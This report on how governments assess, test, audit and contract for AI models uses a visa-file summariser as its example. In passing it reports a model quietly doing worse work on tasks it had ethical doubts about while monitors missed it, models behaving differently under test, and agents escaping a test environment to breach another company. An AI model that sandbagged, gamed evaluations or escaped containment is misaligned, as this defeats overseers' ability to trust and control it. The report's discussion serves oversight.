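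The Canadian government launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It started mainly as a research programme, run through the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council, and has joined test exercises with institutes abroad. It publishes research but doesn't approve models for federal buyers, so a department can't treat its work as a review of the model it wants. The institute would still be a natural place for a central team that tests models for the whole government. The National Research Council already qualifies as a peer reviewer at every level.

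None of these substitutes satisfies the Directive by itself, because the reviewer has to examine the department's system and its AIA. The department could hire an evaluator to do that. The evaluator's published report on the model would then be part of the evidence, and the reviewer could spend its time on visa files instead of repeating general tests.

### What a short test can miss

A short test is a weak basis for approving a model. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model could also do worse work on certain tasks without disclosing it. Immigration files, for example, raise ethical questions, so a model could conceivably summarise a file less thoroughly if its instructions mentioned deportation than if they mentioned a family visit.

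The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

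Even then, a small comparison could miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer who used each file only once would need about 490 files for each stated purpose, so a demonstration with thirty files would be far too small. The reviewer would also have to repeat the comparison for each new version of the model, even if the previous one passed.

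### Testing the task on past cases

Officials can test whether a model helps officers make sound decisions by running it on real past cases and checking the results, even if they don't understand how it works. Using real files also makes it harder for the model to distinguish the test from ordinary use, especially if the reviewer uses the same instructions and software as the live system.

The main part of such a test would be comparing officers with and without summaries, and the number of files needed depends on how often officers disagree anyway. Suppose two officers decide each past file separately, and the reviewer randomly picks one of them to see the summary. If they disagree on 10% of files, the reviewer would need about 870 files, or 1,740 decisions, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point rise in refusals. A routine file in the China pilot took 6 minutes 48 seconds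 before triage, and at that rate the officers would need about 200 hours. Harder files would take longer, but a department that handles hundreds of thousands of applications could spare the time.

Testing whether the summaries disadvantage applicants from one country costs more, because it takes about 870 files from that country alone. The reviewer also needs the files as they stood when the officer decided, without later letters or court papers. An experienced officer can list the important facts in each file beforehand, and the reviewer can then count how many the summary leaves out. The reviewer can't use the original decision as the right answer instead, because it may have been wrong.

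The guide suggests that the department and reviewer decide together whether data with identifying details removed for privacy would still allow a proper review. That often wouldn't be enough for a bias test, because details such as names, nationalities and places of birth might affect the summary. The department would then need legal authority to use the original data and a secure system to process it.

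Testing on past cases is also a poor way to find rare or deliberate failures. If a model makes a serious mistake in one file in a thousand, a sample of 870 files has about a 42% chance of containing no example of it. Few old files will contain hidden instructions, since applicants had no reason to write them before officers used language models. The reviewer therefore has to add invented files with planted attacks, missing pages and contradictory bank statements.

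A department would learn more about the visa summary from a test on this scale than from any system card. It would learn much less about a staff licence, because a reviewer can't assemble past cases for uses that employees haven't thought of yet. The results would also apply only to the version of the model tested. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Peer Review Report Template* has a line for the version number, but a department with hosted access may not know when the version changes.

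## Audit rights and reassessment when the supplier changes the model

A department that has tested a visa summariser knows how one version behaves. To rely on that knowledge later, it must be able to examine the same version again and find out when the supplier replaces it. The fourth and fifth premises depend on these two abilities. The Directive's licence clauses help with access, but they suit software that the supplier hands over, and suppliers don't hand over hosted models.

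### The licence clauses

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, a department that uses software under a proprietary licence must obtain all released versions of the proprietary components from the supplier and safeguard them. The government must keep the right to access and test the system, including those versions, when a "specific audit, investigation, inspection" or similar proceeding makes it necessary. It must also keep the right to authorise outsiders to review and audit the components.

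The November 2024 draft from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat kept both rights almost word for word. It moved the duty to keep versions into a separate clause that covers all software components, including those the government writes itself. Under the 2023 wording, a department could run a model with published weights under an open licence without having to keep a copy of the version it used. The new clause would require it to keep one.

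The wording in force since June 2025 may differ from the draft, but both texts include the rights to test and to appoint auditors. Neither limits these rights to particular impact levels, so they apply to Level I systems as well as Level IV systems.

The right to test would clearly cover a court case over a visa refusal, but it might not cover rerunning several hundred files after each update unless the department called every rerun an audit. Departments therefore also need ordinary permission for routine tests. The word "released" is also a problem because the supplier of a hosted model releases only access to the model, so its lawyers could argue that there is nothing to deliver. On that reading, the supplier could comply by handing over the small program that connects the department to the service, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

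### What each form of hosting allows

| Clause | Hosted access | Commercial model on government computers | Published weights on government computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all released versions | No, because the supplier keeps the model | Yes, if the licence lets the department keep old versions | Yes, by storing a copy |
| Access and test | Outputs only, while the supplier keeps the version available | Outputs, and internals if the department can open the files | Outputs and internals |
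| Appoint outside auditors | Only as far as the supplier's terms allow | Yes, subject to confidentiality terms | Yes, without asking the developer |
| What could fill the gaps | Full logs and a frozen version | A record of what changed in each version | The developer's account of how it trained the model |

When the supplier hosts the model, an auditor may need both the department's logs and the version of the model that was used. Suppose an applicant challenges a refusal 18 months later and argues that the model's summary left out her employer's letter. The department can check this if it logged the documents it sent, its instructions, the model version, the settings and the full summary. But the department can't tell from the logs whether the model would have included the letter if she had been French. To test that, an auditor has to rerun the same version with only her nationality changed,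 so the supplier must have kept that version unchanged and available.

Settings that make a model's answers more repeatable can't replace a frozen version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) explains that these settings reduce random variation within one version but don't guarantee that the supplier still offers that version. A department that kept neither logs nor versions would also be ignoring the judge's warning in *Mehrara* about deleted material.

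A commercial model run on government computers fits the clauses much better, because the department can store each version and decide when to change versions. But if the licence expires with the contract, the department might have to delete old versions just when a court wants to see them. The supplier may also deliver the model in a form that staff can run but not inspect.

A department that runs a model with published weights can meet all three clauses by itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need such models because no supplier can withdraw them, and because a government "cannot verify what it cannot inspect". The first reason is strong, but the second is overstated, since a department can verify a good deal about a model by testing its output.

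These advantages shrink if another company runs the model. A hosting company may compress an open-weight model to save computing power, which can change its answers. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosting companies on four transparency criteria. Six of the companies, including the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services, met three criteria. The main gaps were in disclosing compression and changes made by the original developer.

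A contractor can create a further gap in auditing. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) describes projects in which the supplier controls the model, the contractor controls the instructions and connecting software, and the public body receives outputs with no audit trail. It proposes publishing the instructions in numbered versions that procurement documents can cite. This takes little effort and would help a department work out whether the contractor or the model caused a change in its summaries.

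### Pinned versions and silent changes

Some suppliers let customers "pin" a model, which means choosing a specific version and staying on it. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents, terms and services of nine suppliers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented how to pin one. Customers can also use an alias, a general name that the supplier points at whichever version it currently recommends. Only two suppliers published a central list of the versions behind their aliases. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has changed the model version behind it several times. If a department had built a summariser on that alias, its model would have changed repeatedly without the department changing its own code.

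Even when a department pins a model version, the supplier can change the standing instructions, content filters, available tools or request-routing rules without changing the version name. A stricter filter might, for example, cause a summariser to omit an asylum seeker's account of torture. Seven of the nine suppliers published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. A department that relies on a system card therefore has to trust the supplier that the card describes the model in use.

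Six of the nine suppliers also had terms that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside evaluation. An audit firm that also builds AI products might compete with OpenAI, even though an immigration department doesn't, so the firm's lawyers could tell it to decline the work.

An agency can pin a model version only until the supplier retires it. After that, nobody can rerun an old file on that version, however good the logs are. With hosted access, the right to test "all released versions" is therefore of little use unless the supplier stores retired versions and restores them for auditors for as long as applicants can still challenge decisions. This should cost far less than continuing to offer each version to every customer.

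These findings are based on what suppliers offer the general public, and a government contract may provide better terms on testing and retirement. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

### How much access an audit needs

Neither text of the Directive defines "access", and suppliers and auditors disagree about how much is necessary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on three kinds of audit. The experiments varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could train to analyse the results.

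One audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. A second audit tested whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. A third looked for lies told by four language models. Access to one layer of the model's internal calculations was crucial, but access to more didn't always help with kinds of lie that were new to the auditor.

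The fairness result is encouraging for the visa summary, because a department worried about bias can buy more queries even if the supplier won't open up the model. But Goyal and colleagues obtained it with 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers that took five inputs each, which are much simpler than a model that reads a 40-page visa file. The result on substituted responses is less encouraging, because it concerns the supplier's honesty about what its model produced, which a customer with hosted access would find hard to check.

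An audit right can also be worth little in practice. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. A department whose contract grants only a "right to audit" might face similar limits. Its lawyers should specify who chooses the questions, which versions the auditors may run, and who decides what they can publish.

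The fourth premise therefore holds only partly for hosted access. A department can usually audit how the model behaves today, but it needs the supplier's help to audit last year's version or inspect the internals of any version.

### Which changes need a new assessment

The Government of Canada's scope guide treats a system as new if a change to its scope or functionality could affect the decision. The department must then complete an updated AIA. Upgrades to "analytical capabilities or functioning" count, as does using the system for different clients or another service. Regular maintenance, security patches and as-is moves to cloud hosting don't count, and neither does retraining unless it significantly affects what the system can do or how it works.

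This rule suits IRCC's visa triage models, for which the National Research Council endorsed a three-month retraining cycle. Because IRCC retrains the models itself, it can run the same applications through the old and new decision trees, list every file that changes tier, and hold back the new tree until someone has checked the list. If few files change tier, the exemption for retraining is justified.

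An update from a supplier is harder to classify. The release notes will probably describe gains on general tests, but a model can improve on those while leaving more out of its visa summaries. The department has to test the new version on visa files to learn whether the change is significant, but the guide doesn't require this. The safest approach is to assume that any new version could affect decisions until a test suggests otherwise, though officials with a backlog will be tempted to assume that it won't.

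Replacing the model behind a product should be an easier case. If the company that sells a summariser moves from one supplier's model to another's, the system's functioning has changed on any ordinary reading, and Gray Swan's results show how differently even two models from one supplier can behave. It is harder for the department to find out that the model has changed. A product may also switch models from one request to the next, sending easy files to a cheaper one. None of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses this routing in its replies, so the department may not be able to tell from its logs which model wrote a summary.

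Suppose the officers' assistant gains an agent feature that lets it update the case system. The model may be unchanged, but the system does something new, so it needs an updated AIA if it supports decisions about clients. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also argues that the Directive may extend to agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions. The Government of Canada's guide on agents offers a clearer test than the scope guide, because it tells departments to reassess when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. An administrator can check for all of these changes without running an experiment. The Treasury Board could make that list binding for every general-purpose model and add version changes to it.

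The exemption for cloud hosting could cause mistakes because an official could easily record two different changes as a change of hosting. Moving the department's own copy of a model to rented computers changes little. Replacing that copy with the supplier's hosted service might produce identical summaries on the first day, but the department would no longer control later versions.

Even when officials classify a change correctly, they may assess it too late. They are supposed to finish the AIA before a system handles real cases, but a new version behind an alias is already handling them by the time anyone notices. Only a department that has pinned its version can assess the next one before using it. The scope guide's list of other documents that may need updating includes the privacy assessment and legal advice but not the peer review, so a department might keep relying on a review of the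 previous version.

The form may not prompt officials to consider any of this. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking departments whether their team would regularly retrain the model or review its rules. A department with hosted access could truthfully answer "no" even if the supplier replaced the model every few months.

### Eight months on one test

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The most recent changes to the Directive took almost as long, seven months from the consultation draft to the amendments of June 2025. The Directive's two-year review cycle, counted from those amendments, runs to June 2027.

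The scores show how quickly an assessment can go out of date if its safeguards depend on what models can't do. In March, an official could reasonably have written that an assistant couldn't work through an unfamiliar task alone, but by November that would have been a poor basis for deciding its permissions. The scores belong to different models, so no department's installed system improved this much by itself, and a reasoning test doesn't measure how well a model summarises visa files.

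GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of about 30 points came from the test setup. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that changes to the software around a model are routine maintenance.

The two-year cycle is less of a problem than these dates suggest. Duties to test for bias, monitor results and offer recourse remain useful as models improve. The questionnaire goes out of date sooner, but the Secretariat can revise it separately. Departments also decide when to review each AIA, so they can do it for every new version instead of every January.

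### Retesting on a fixed set of cases

The most practical remedy is for the department to test each new version automatically on a fixed set of cases before accepting it. For the visa summary, it could reuse the past and invented files from the peer review, along with the officers' lists of important facts. The department would run both the current and new versions and switch only if the results stayed within limits it had chosen beforehand.

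The department needs fewer files if it tests both versions on the same ones. Suppose the old version omits an important document from 2% of files and the new one from 4%, because the new version corrects the omission in 1% of files and introduces it in another 3%. The department would need about 780 files for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. With separate files for each version, it would need about 1,140 per version. The officers' lists take the most work to produce, but the department can reuse them for the next update.

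The agency should compare each new version of the model with both the version it originally assessed and the version being replaced. Ten updates could each make too little difference to matter and still add up to a summariser very different from the one the peer reviewers considered.

With hosted access, the department sends its fixed set of test files to the supplier for every test, and they could end up in training data unless the contract forbids it. The department should therefore hold some files back and replace others each year, which would also let it add new kinds of document. The set won't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. It also tests only the summaries, and a new version that writes more confidently might omit nothing and still make officers less likely to open the full file.

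### Notice and monitoring

A department can retest in time only if it knows about the change beforehand. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: new capabilities, drift in behaviour, and changes to components. The component trigger could cover filters and routing rules, which version names don't capture. They also note that AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. Canada's exemption for retraining that has no "significant" effect is similarly vague.

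Suppliers would still decide which changes to announce. As a check, a department could run 20 of its test cases every night and compare the results with those of earlier nights. Answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, but a sudden shift would give the department grounds to ask the supplier what had changed.

Monitoring live cases finds faults only after they have affected applicants. Suppose an unannounced update raises the omission rate from 2% to 4%, and officers check 50 random summaries a week against the full files. They would need about ten weeks for an 80% chance of confirming the increase. By then, a department summarising 5,000 files a week would have produced about 1,000 more faulty summaries than with the old version.

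Departments still need to monitor live cases, which can reveal changes in how officers work and faults that don't appear in the test set. The Government of Canada's guide on agents recommends that experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand for comparison. It also recommends regular audits and a way to stop the agent that the agent itself doesn't control.

### Safety cases and planning for withdrawal

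AIGS Canada posted its recommendations to the fourth review on 8 January 2025, the last day of the consultation. It called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning, in addition to the mandatory safety cases described earlier.

A safety case would handle model changes better than an AIA, whose score does not show whether the evidence behind it is still valid. A safety case for the visa summary might include the claim that the model omits an important document from no more than 2% of files, supported by a test of a named version. When the version changed, that test would no longer support the claim, and a reader could see which claims needed a new test.

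The group's comparison with nuclear power and aviation is harder to apply. Reactor and aircraft designs change slowly, and specialist regulators can refuse to approve them. A department might have dozens of uses for a model that changes several times a year, and it wouldn't need outside approval for any use below Level IV. Without a competent, independent reader, a safety case could become a long defence of a decision officials have already made. Requiring one for every summariser would be excessive, but it seems reasonable for an agent that can approve applications or alter case records. The scope guide published with the June 2025 amendments doesn't mention safety cases and still relies on an updated AIA after a significant change.

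Scenario planning would be easier to adopt. The obvious scenario for a department with hosted access is that the supplier retires the version it uses, which will eventually happen. The 2023 text requires recovery and continuity plans at the higher impact levels. The 2024 draft would have dropped this requirement because government security policy already covers the subject. But continuity plans mainly deal with outages, after which the same system returns. A retired model may never return, and its replacement may fail the retest. If the department no longer has enough officers to read the full files, it will have to use the replacement anyway.

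## Contracts and bargaining power between governments and model suppliers

A department can do little about a replacement model that fails its tests unless its contract lets it refuse the replacement or cancel. It has to negotiate those rights before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. The sixth premise, that an AIA can alter or stop a purchase, therefore depends on when officials do the assessment and who negotiates the contract.

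### Where an assessment falls in the buying sequence

A Canadian department that buys a model may well sign the contract between its design-stage AIA and its pre-launch AIA. The design-stage AIA can still influence the contract, but the department may not have chosen a system yet. By the time the pre-launch AIA describes the real system, the department may owe several years of payments.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, sets out the US government's rules for each stage of buying AI. OMB, which Vought directs, issued it alongside its rules on high-impact uses (M-25-21).

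| Stage | What M-25-22 asks of the agency | What a bad assessment can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | List foreseeable uses and judge whether any is likely to be high-impact | Narrow or drop the project |
| Inviting bids | Tell bidders about likely high-impact uses and the documents they must supply | Set conditions for every bidder |
| Choosing a bid | Test the products as far as practicable and look for new risks | Reject a product |
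| Running the contract | Monitor the system and its risks | Suspend use, if the contract allows it |
| Renewal | Apply the memo before extending an older contract | End the purchase |

The best time for a government to ask about a model is when it invites bids. Vought gives the example of requiring suppliers to provide enough information to complete the impact assessment. An immigration department buying a visa summariser could ask who collected the training data and how often the model follows hidden instructions, and a supplier that refused to answer might lose the sale.

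M-25-22 also requires contract terms that keep an assessment useful after signing. Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to evaluate the system regularly, using data the agencies choose. The memo also says suppliers shouldn't have access to the test data, which is hard to arrange when they host the model. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

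This sequence works less well for an assistant meant for all staff. Agencies have to judge whether a system is "likely to host high-impact AI use cases". A chatbot with 10,000 users probably is, but the agency would then need documents about uses it can't yet describe. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The exemption probably doesn't cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI features, so the same product could become subject to the rules as staff change how they work.

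### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, announced that agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 per company. The deals came out of GSA's efforts to negotiate on behalf of the whole government. Edwards (2025) criticises them in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*.

Nobody could have completed an AIA for such an agreement, because no department had named a decision for the model to support. If an immigration office later wants to use the model for visa summaries, GSA will already have settled the price and the main terms. The office can decide against that use, but it can't make answers about the training data a condition of the original deal. The offers also came a few weeks too early for M-25-22, which applies to bids that agencies invite from 30 September 2025 onward and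 to later renewals. An agency might therefore not have to follow the memo until it renewed its one-dollar deal.

A price of $1 also removes some of the usual checks, because governments commonly require competition and senior approval only above a certain contract value. Smaller suppliers may be unable to match the price. Applicants face the same risk at any price, but a proper assessment is hard to justify to a manager when the software is nearly free. Comparing officers' decisions with and without visa summaries, for example, could take about 200 hours of their time.

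The larger costs come after the offer ends. By then, staff have written instructions for one model, connected it to their files and got used to it, so switching is expensive. OMB anticipated this problem four months before the deals, in a footnote to M-25-22 suggesting that agencies could favour suppliers that avoid bulk pricing, exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one company.

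Edwards argues that the deals are about power rather than price. The government could come to rely on the two companies, and a breach at either could expose sensitive data from many agencies. Edwards also cites the Roosevelt Institute, which observed that federal workers often have to correct AI's mistakes on top of their normal duties. This is an opinion piece from the month the deals were announced, so it can't show what they led to.

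A reasonable argument for the offers is that agencies could try several companies' models for almost nothing, since GSA also reached an agreement with Google. An agency that found a serious fault in the first month could stop without wasting much money. But stopping becomes harder as people come to depend on the model, so agencies should assess their uses during the low-price period.

GSA was still signing discount agreements in October 2026, when it made its first direct contract with a small business under the OneGov programme. The Maryland firm will offer discounts on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

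### Disclosure rules triggered by the purchase

A second OMB memo, M-26-04, applies as soon as an agency buys a language model, whatever the agency plans to do with it. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order's two principles, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral.

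Agencies have to ask every bidder for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

They must also request information about a model that comes inside other software, so the memo covers some of the purchases that departments are most likely to overlook. If the planned use calls for it, they can ask for more, including the supplier's standing instructions to the model, the types of output its filters restrict, its bias tests and any changes a reseller made. The list of filters could be especially useful for visa files, because a filter can affect what a summary leaves out.

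The memo's purpose limits its value for impact assessment. OMB says agencies should limit their extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles, but a politically neutral model can still misread Punjabi property deeds. Agencies may use the answers more broadly when comparing bids if they state this in the invitation to bid. OMB also advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable, and acknowledges that resellers may know less than developers.

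Under M-26-04, agencies should make the disclosure terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. They need to add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending one. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the weak scrutiny of existing contracts and the fact that suppliers may evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is the more lasting problem, because existing contracts eventually come up for renewal. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

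The Pentagon issued templates for applying M-26-04 on 20 October 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) says they consist of a form for choosing which disclosures to require, standard wording for inviting bids, and contract language. Officials must comply with M-26-04's principles but can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The guidance makes the supplier's documents a formal part of its bid, and the buyer can most easily insist on them at the bidding stage.

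### What the GSA clause gives a buyer

The most detailed contract terms are in a GSA clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA published the final wording at the end of September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. This includes chatbots, agents and office software, so staff licences are covered.

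Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe the main terms:

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | Give access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Only "reasonable efforts" |
| Harmful changes | Report within seven days any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change |
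| Testing | Let the government run automated tests on the system its staff use | "Best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Records | Summarise the system's intermediate steps, sources and choice of model, and any access by human reviewers | Only what the system does and records |
| End of the contract | Delete government data and custom versions of the model, and document the deletion | Unless the government directs otherwise in writing |

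The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. A department whose assessment revealed a fault could stop officers from using the summaries the same day. Of these rules, this one supports the sixth premise most directly, though suspending a model doesn't by itself get the money back.

Several terms would solve problems with hosted access. Wiley notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier's standard ban on benchmarking should not stop the government from running its tests. The record of which model handled a request would let an auditor tell whether a cheaper model had summarised a visa file. GSA says the summary of intermediate steps is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

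During the evaluation window, a department with a prepared set of test files could run both versions within days and have time to examine the differences. It probably couldn't get a fresh peer review, for which Canada suggests one to three months. Some suppliers already give notice longer than the window. Zava points out that on 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But notice doesn't help much unless the buyer can use the replacement during that time.

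Buying through a contractor that doesn't control the model weakens the government's protection when the model is retired, because the contractor can't keep it running after its developer shuts it down. The contractor must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

The deletion rule could also make later audits harder. Suppose a department paid a supplier to train a model further on visa files, and an applicant went to court after the contract ended. The supplier might already have deleted the only copy of the version that summarised her file. Before the contract closes, the department should ask for a copy or order the supplier in writing to keep one.

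### Three versions of the clause

GSA released a first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA soon postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April. The draft was much broader than the final version. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, it covered AI that contractors used in their own work as well as AI they sold to the government. It would also have banned foreign AI.

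The second draft, in June, made several concessions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protection for trade secrets, a limit on what suppliers might owe for removing a system, and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft had stricter terms on "unbiased AI". The draft also divided suppliers into four roles.

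More than 75 comments followed, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the main objections. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and said it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. The chip company Nvidia had the opposite worry, that the rule would put duties on publishers of open models who never see government data and have no contract with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that contractors can answer only for what they control and generally can't force a model's developer to disclose intermediate steps.

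This last argument is sound but incomplete. A reseller has no access to the developer's records, and a clause it can't obey would drive it away or lead it to make promises it can't keep. But the department still has to answer to the applicant, and it won't get an explanation if neither the reseller nor the developer owes it one. The department would do better to buy from a company that can provide the records, or to keep the reseller's product out of decisions about people.

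GSA accepted much of the industry's case. The final clause doesn't apply to tools that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Contractors must pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The supplier's liability for removing a system after termination for cause can't exceed 25% of the affected order. The limits on foreign control exempt models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not those that release only their weights. Few models qualify, since most "open" ones come without their training data.

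GSA also changed the clause's definition of covered outputs. Companies had asked it to exclude logs and similar system data, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm, and the final definition leaves out "technical system-level generated information". The exclusion is understandable because logs can reveal how a supplier's product works. But an auditor needs them to reconstruct a visa summary, so a department should ask for them separately.

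The final clause is tougher on suppliers in one respect. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, and the final version drops that condition.

Civil society groups worried mainly about political pressure on suppliers. They welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, as did Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist whose reaction gave *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) its title. The clause now calls for reasonable efforts to make models factual and objective. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording much less harmful, but said an official could still use it to coerce a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows what that means.

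If a model's summaries were slanted against applicants from one country, an agency would want the supplier to correct it. But the supplier could be reluctant to act if it had to guess which corrections an official might consider ideological. An impact assessment that used a test with a defined result, such as whether changing the country on an applicant's passport changes the summary, would leave less room for dispute about whether a correction was ideological.

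The clause could also change quickly, because GSA issued it as a class deviation, which alters purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that such a change lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Officials may add new terms to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something of value in return. An agency with an existing one-dollar deal may therefore have to offer the supplier something more for the right to test the model.

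### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". After the two sides fell out, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, calls this a "very public breakup" and says GSA's draft AI clause came just afterward, in March.

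The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse even a very large customer's conditions, and that the customer can respond by cutting it off entirely. The March draft would have settled the same question in the government's favour for many other suppliers by giving the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring report that GSA pulled back from this wording in June after strong industry opposition. The government evidently found it harder to impose the same terms on the whole market than to stop buying from one company.

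A supplier's limits on use can act as an extra safeguard in an impact assessment. OpenAI's terms, for example, once barred customers from using its models for decisions about migration. A contract that allows every lawful purpose removes this safeguard, so the department must rely on the law and its own rules. That is defensible, since elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide what officials may do. But the law often permits unwise uses, which is one reason for assessing them.

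The order to stop using Anthropic's products also shows that an assessment may count for little. An agency could have tested one of the company's models thoroughly, found it the best for its work, and still have had to replace it because of a disagreement in another department. It could have reused the test files to assess the replacement, but the earlier results would have been of little use.

### Canada as buyer and shareholder

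Canada has less purchasing power than the United States, but it is about to buy more. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reports that the November 2026 budget provides C$1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund. The fund will pay for major IT projects as well as AI, and averages C$200 million a year across the whole government. The government also plans to shrink the public service by 10% by 2029. If immigration officers are among those who leave, the department will find it harder to check summaries against full files and to stop using a model that fails.

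A new agency, Digital Transformation Canada, will lead the adoption of AI and absorb Shared Services Canada, which peer reviewed IRCC's tool for visitor records. A reviewer from the new agency would be assessing technology that their own employer is responsible for promoting.

On 29 October 2026, the government also committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses and governments. At the resulting valuation of C$35.7 billion, the stake would be about 4.5%. Prime Minister Mark Carney argues in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) that Canadians need a domestic supplier to control where their data goes, and adds, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed."

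Suppose that IRCC then tests a Cohere model for visa summaries and finds that it often follows hidden instructions. Publishing the result would protect applicants but could also reduce the value of a public investment. Pressure to soften the finding is more likely to come from above than from the officials who run the test, who have no personal stake, or from the loss of one contract, which would hardly affect a company of Cohere's size. Ministers have publicly tied the company's success to Canada's, so officials might soften the finding without anyone asking them to.

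The government responds that this is a commercial investment made alongside private investors, and that it will pay in stages and monitor Cohere's commitments, which include 1,000 new technical jobs, C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure, and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Staged payments and monitoring hold the company to its promises about jobs and investment, but they don't determine who will assess Cohere's models when a department wants to buy them. The safety institute would be a natural choice, but it is also a federal programme and already works with the company.

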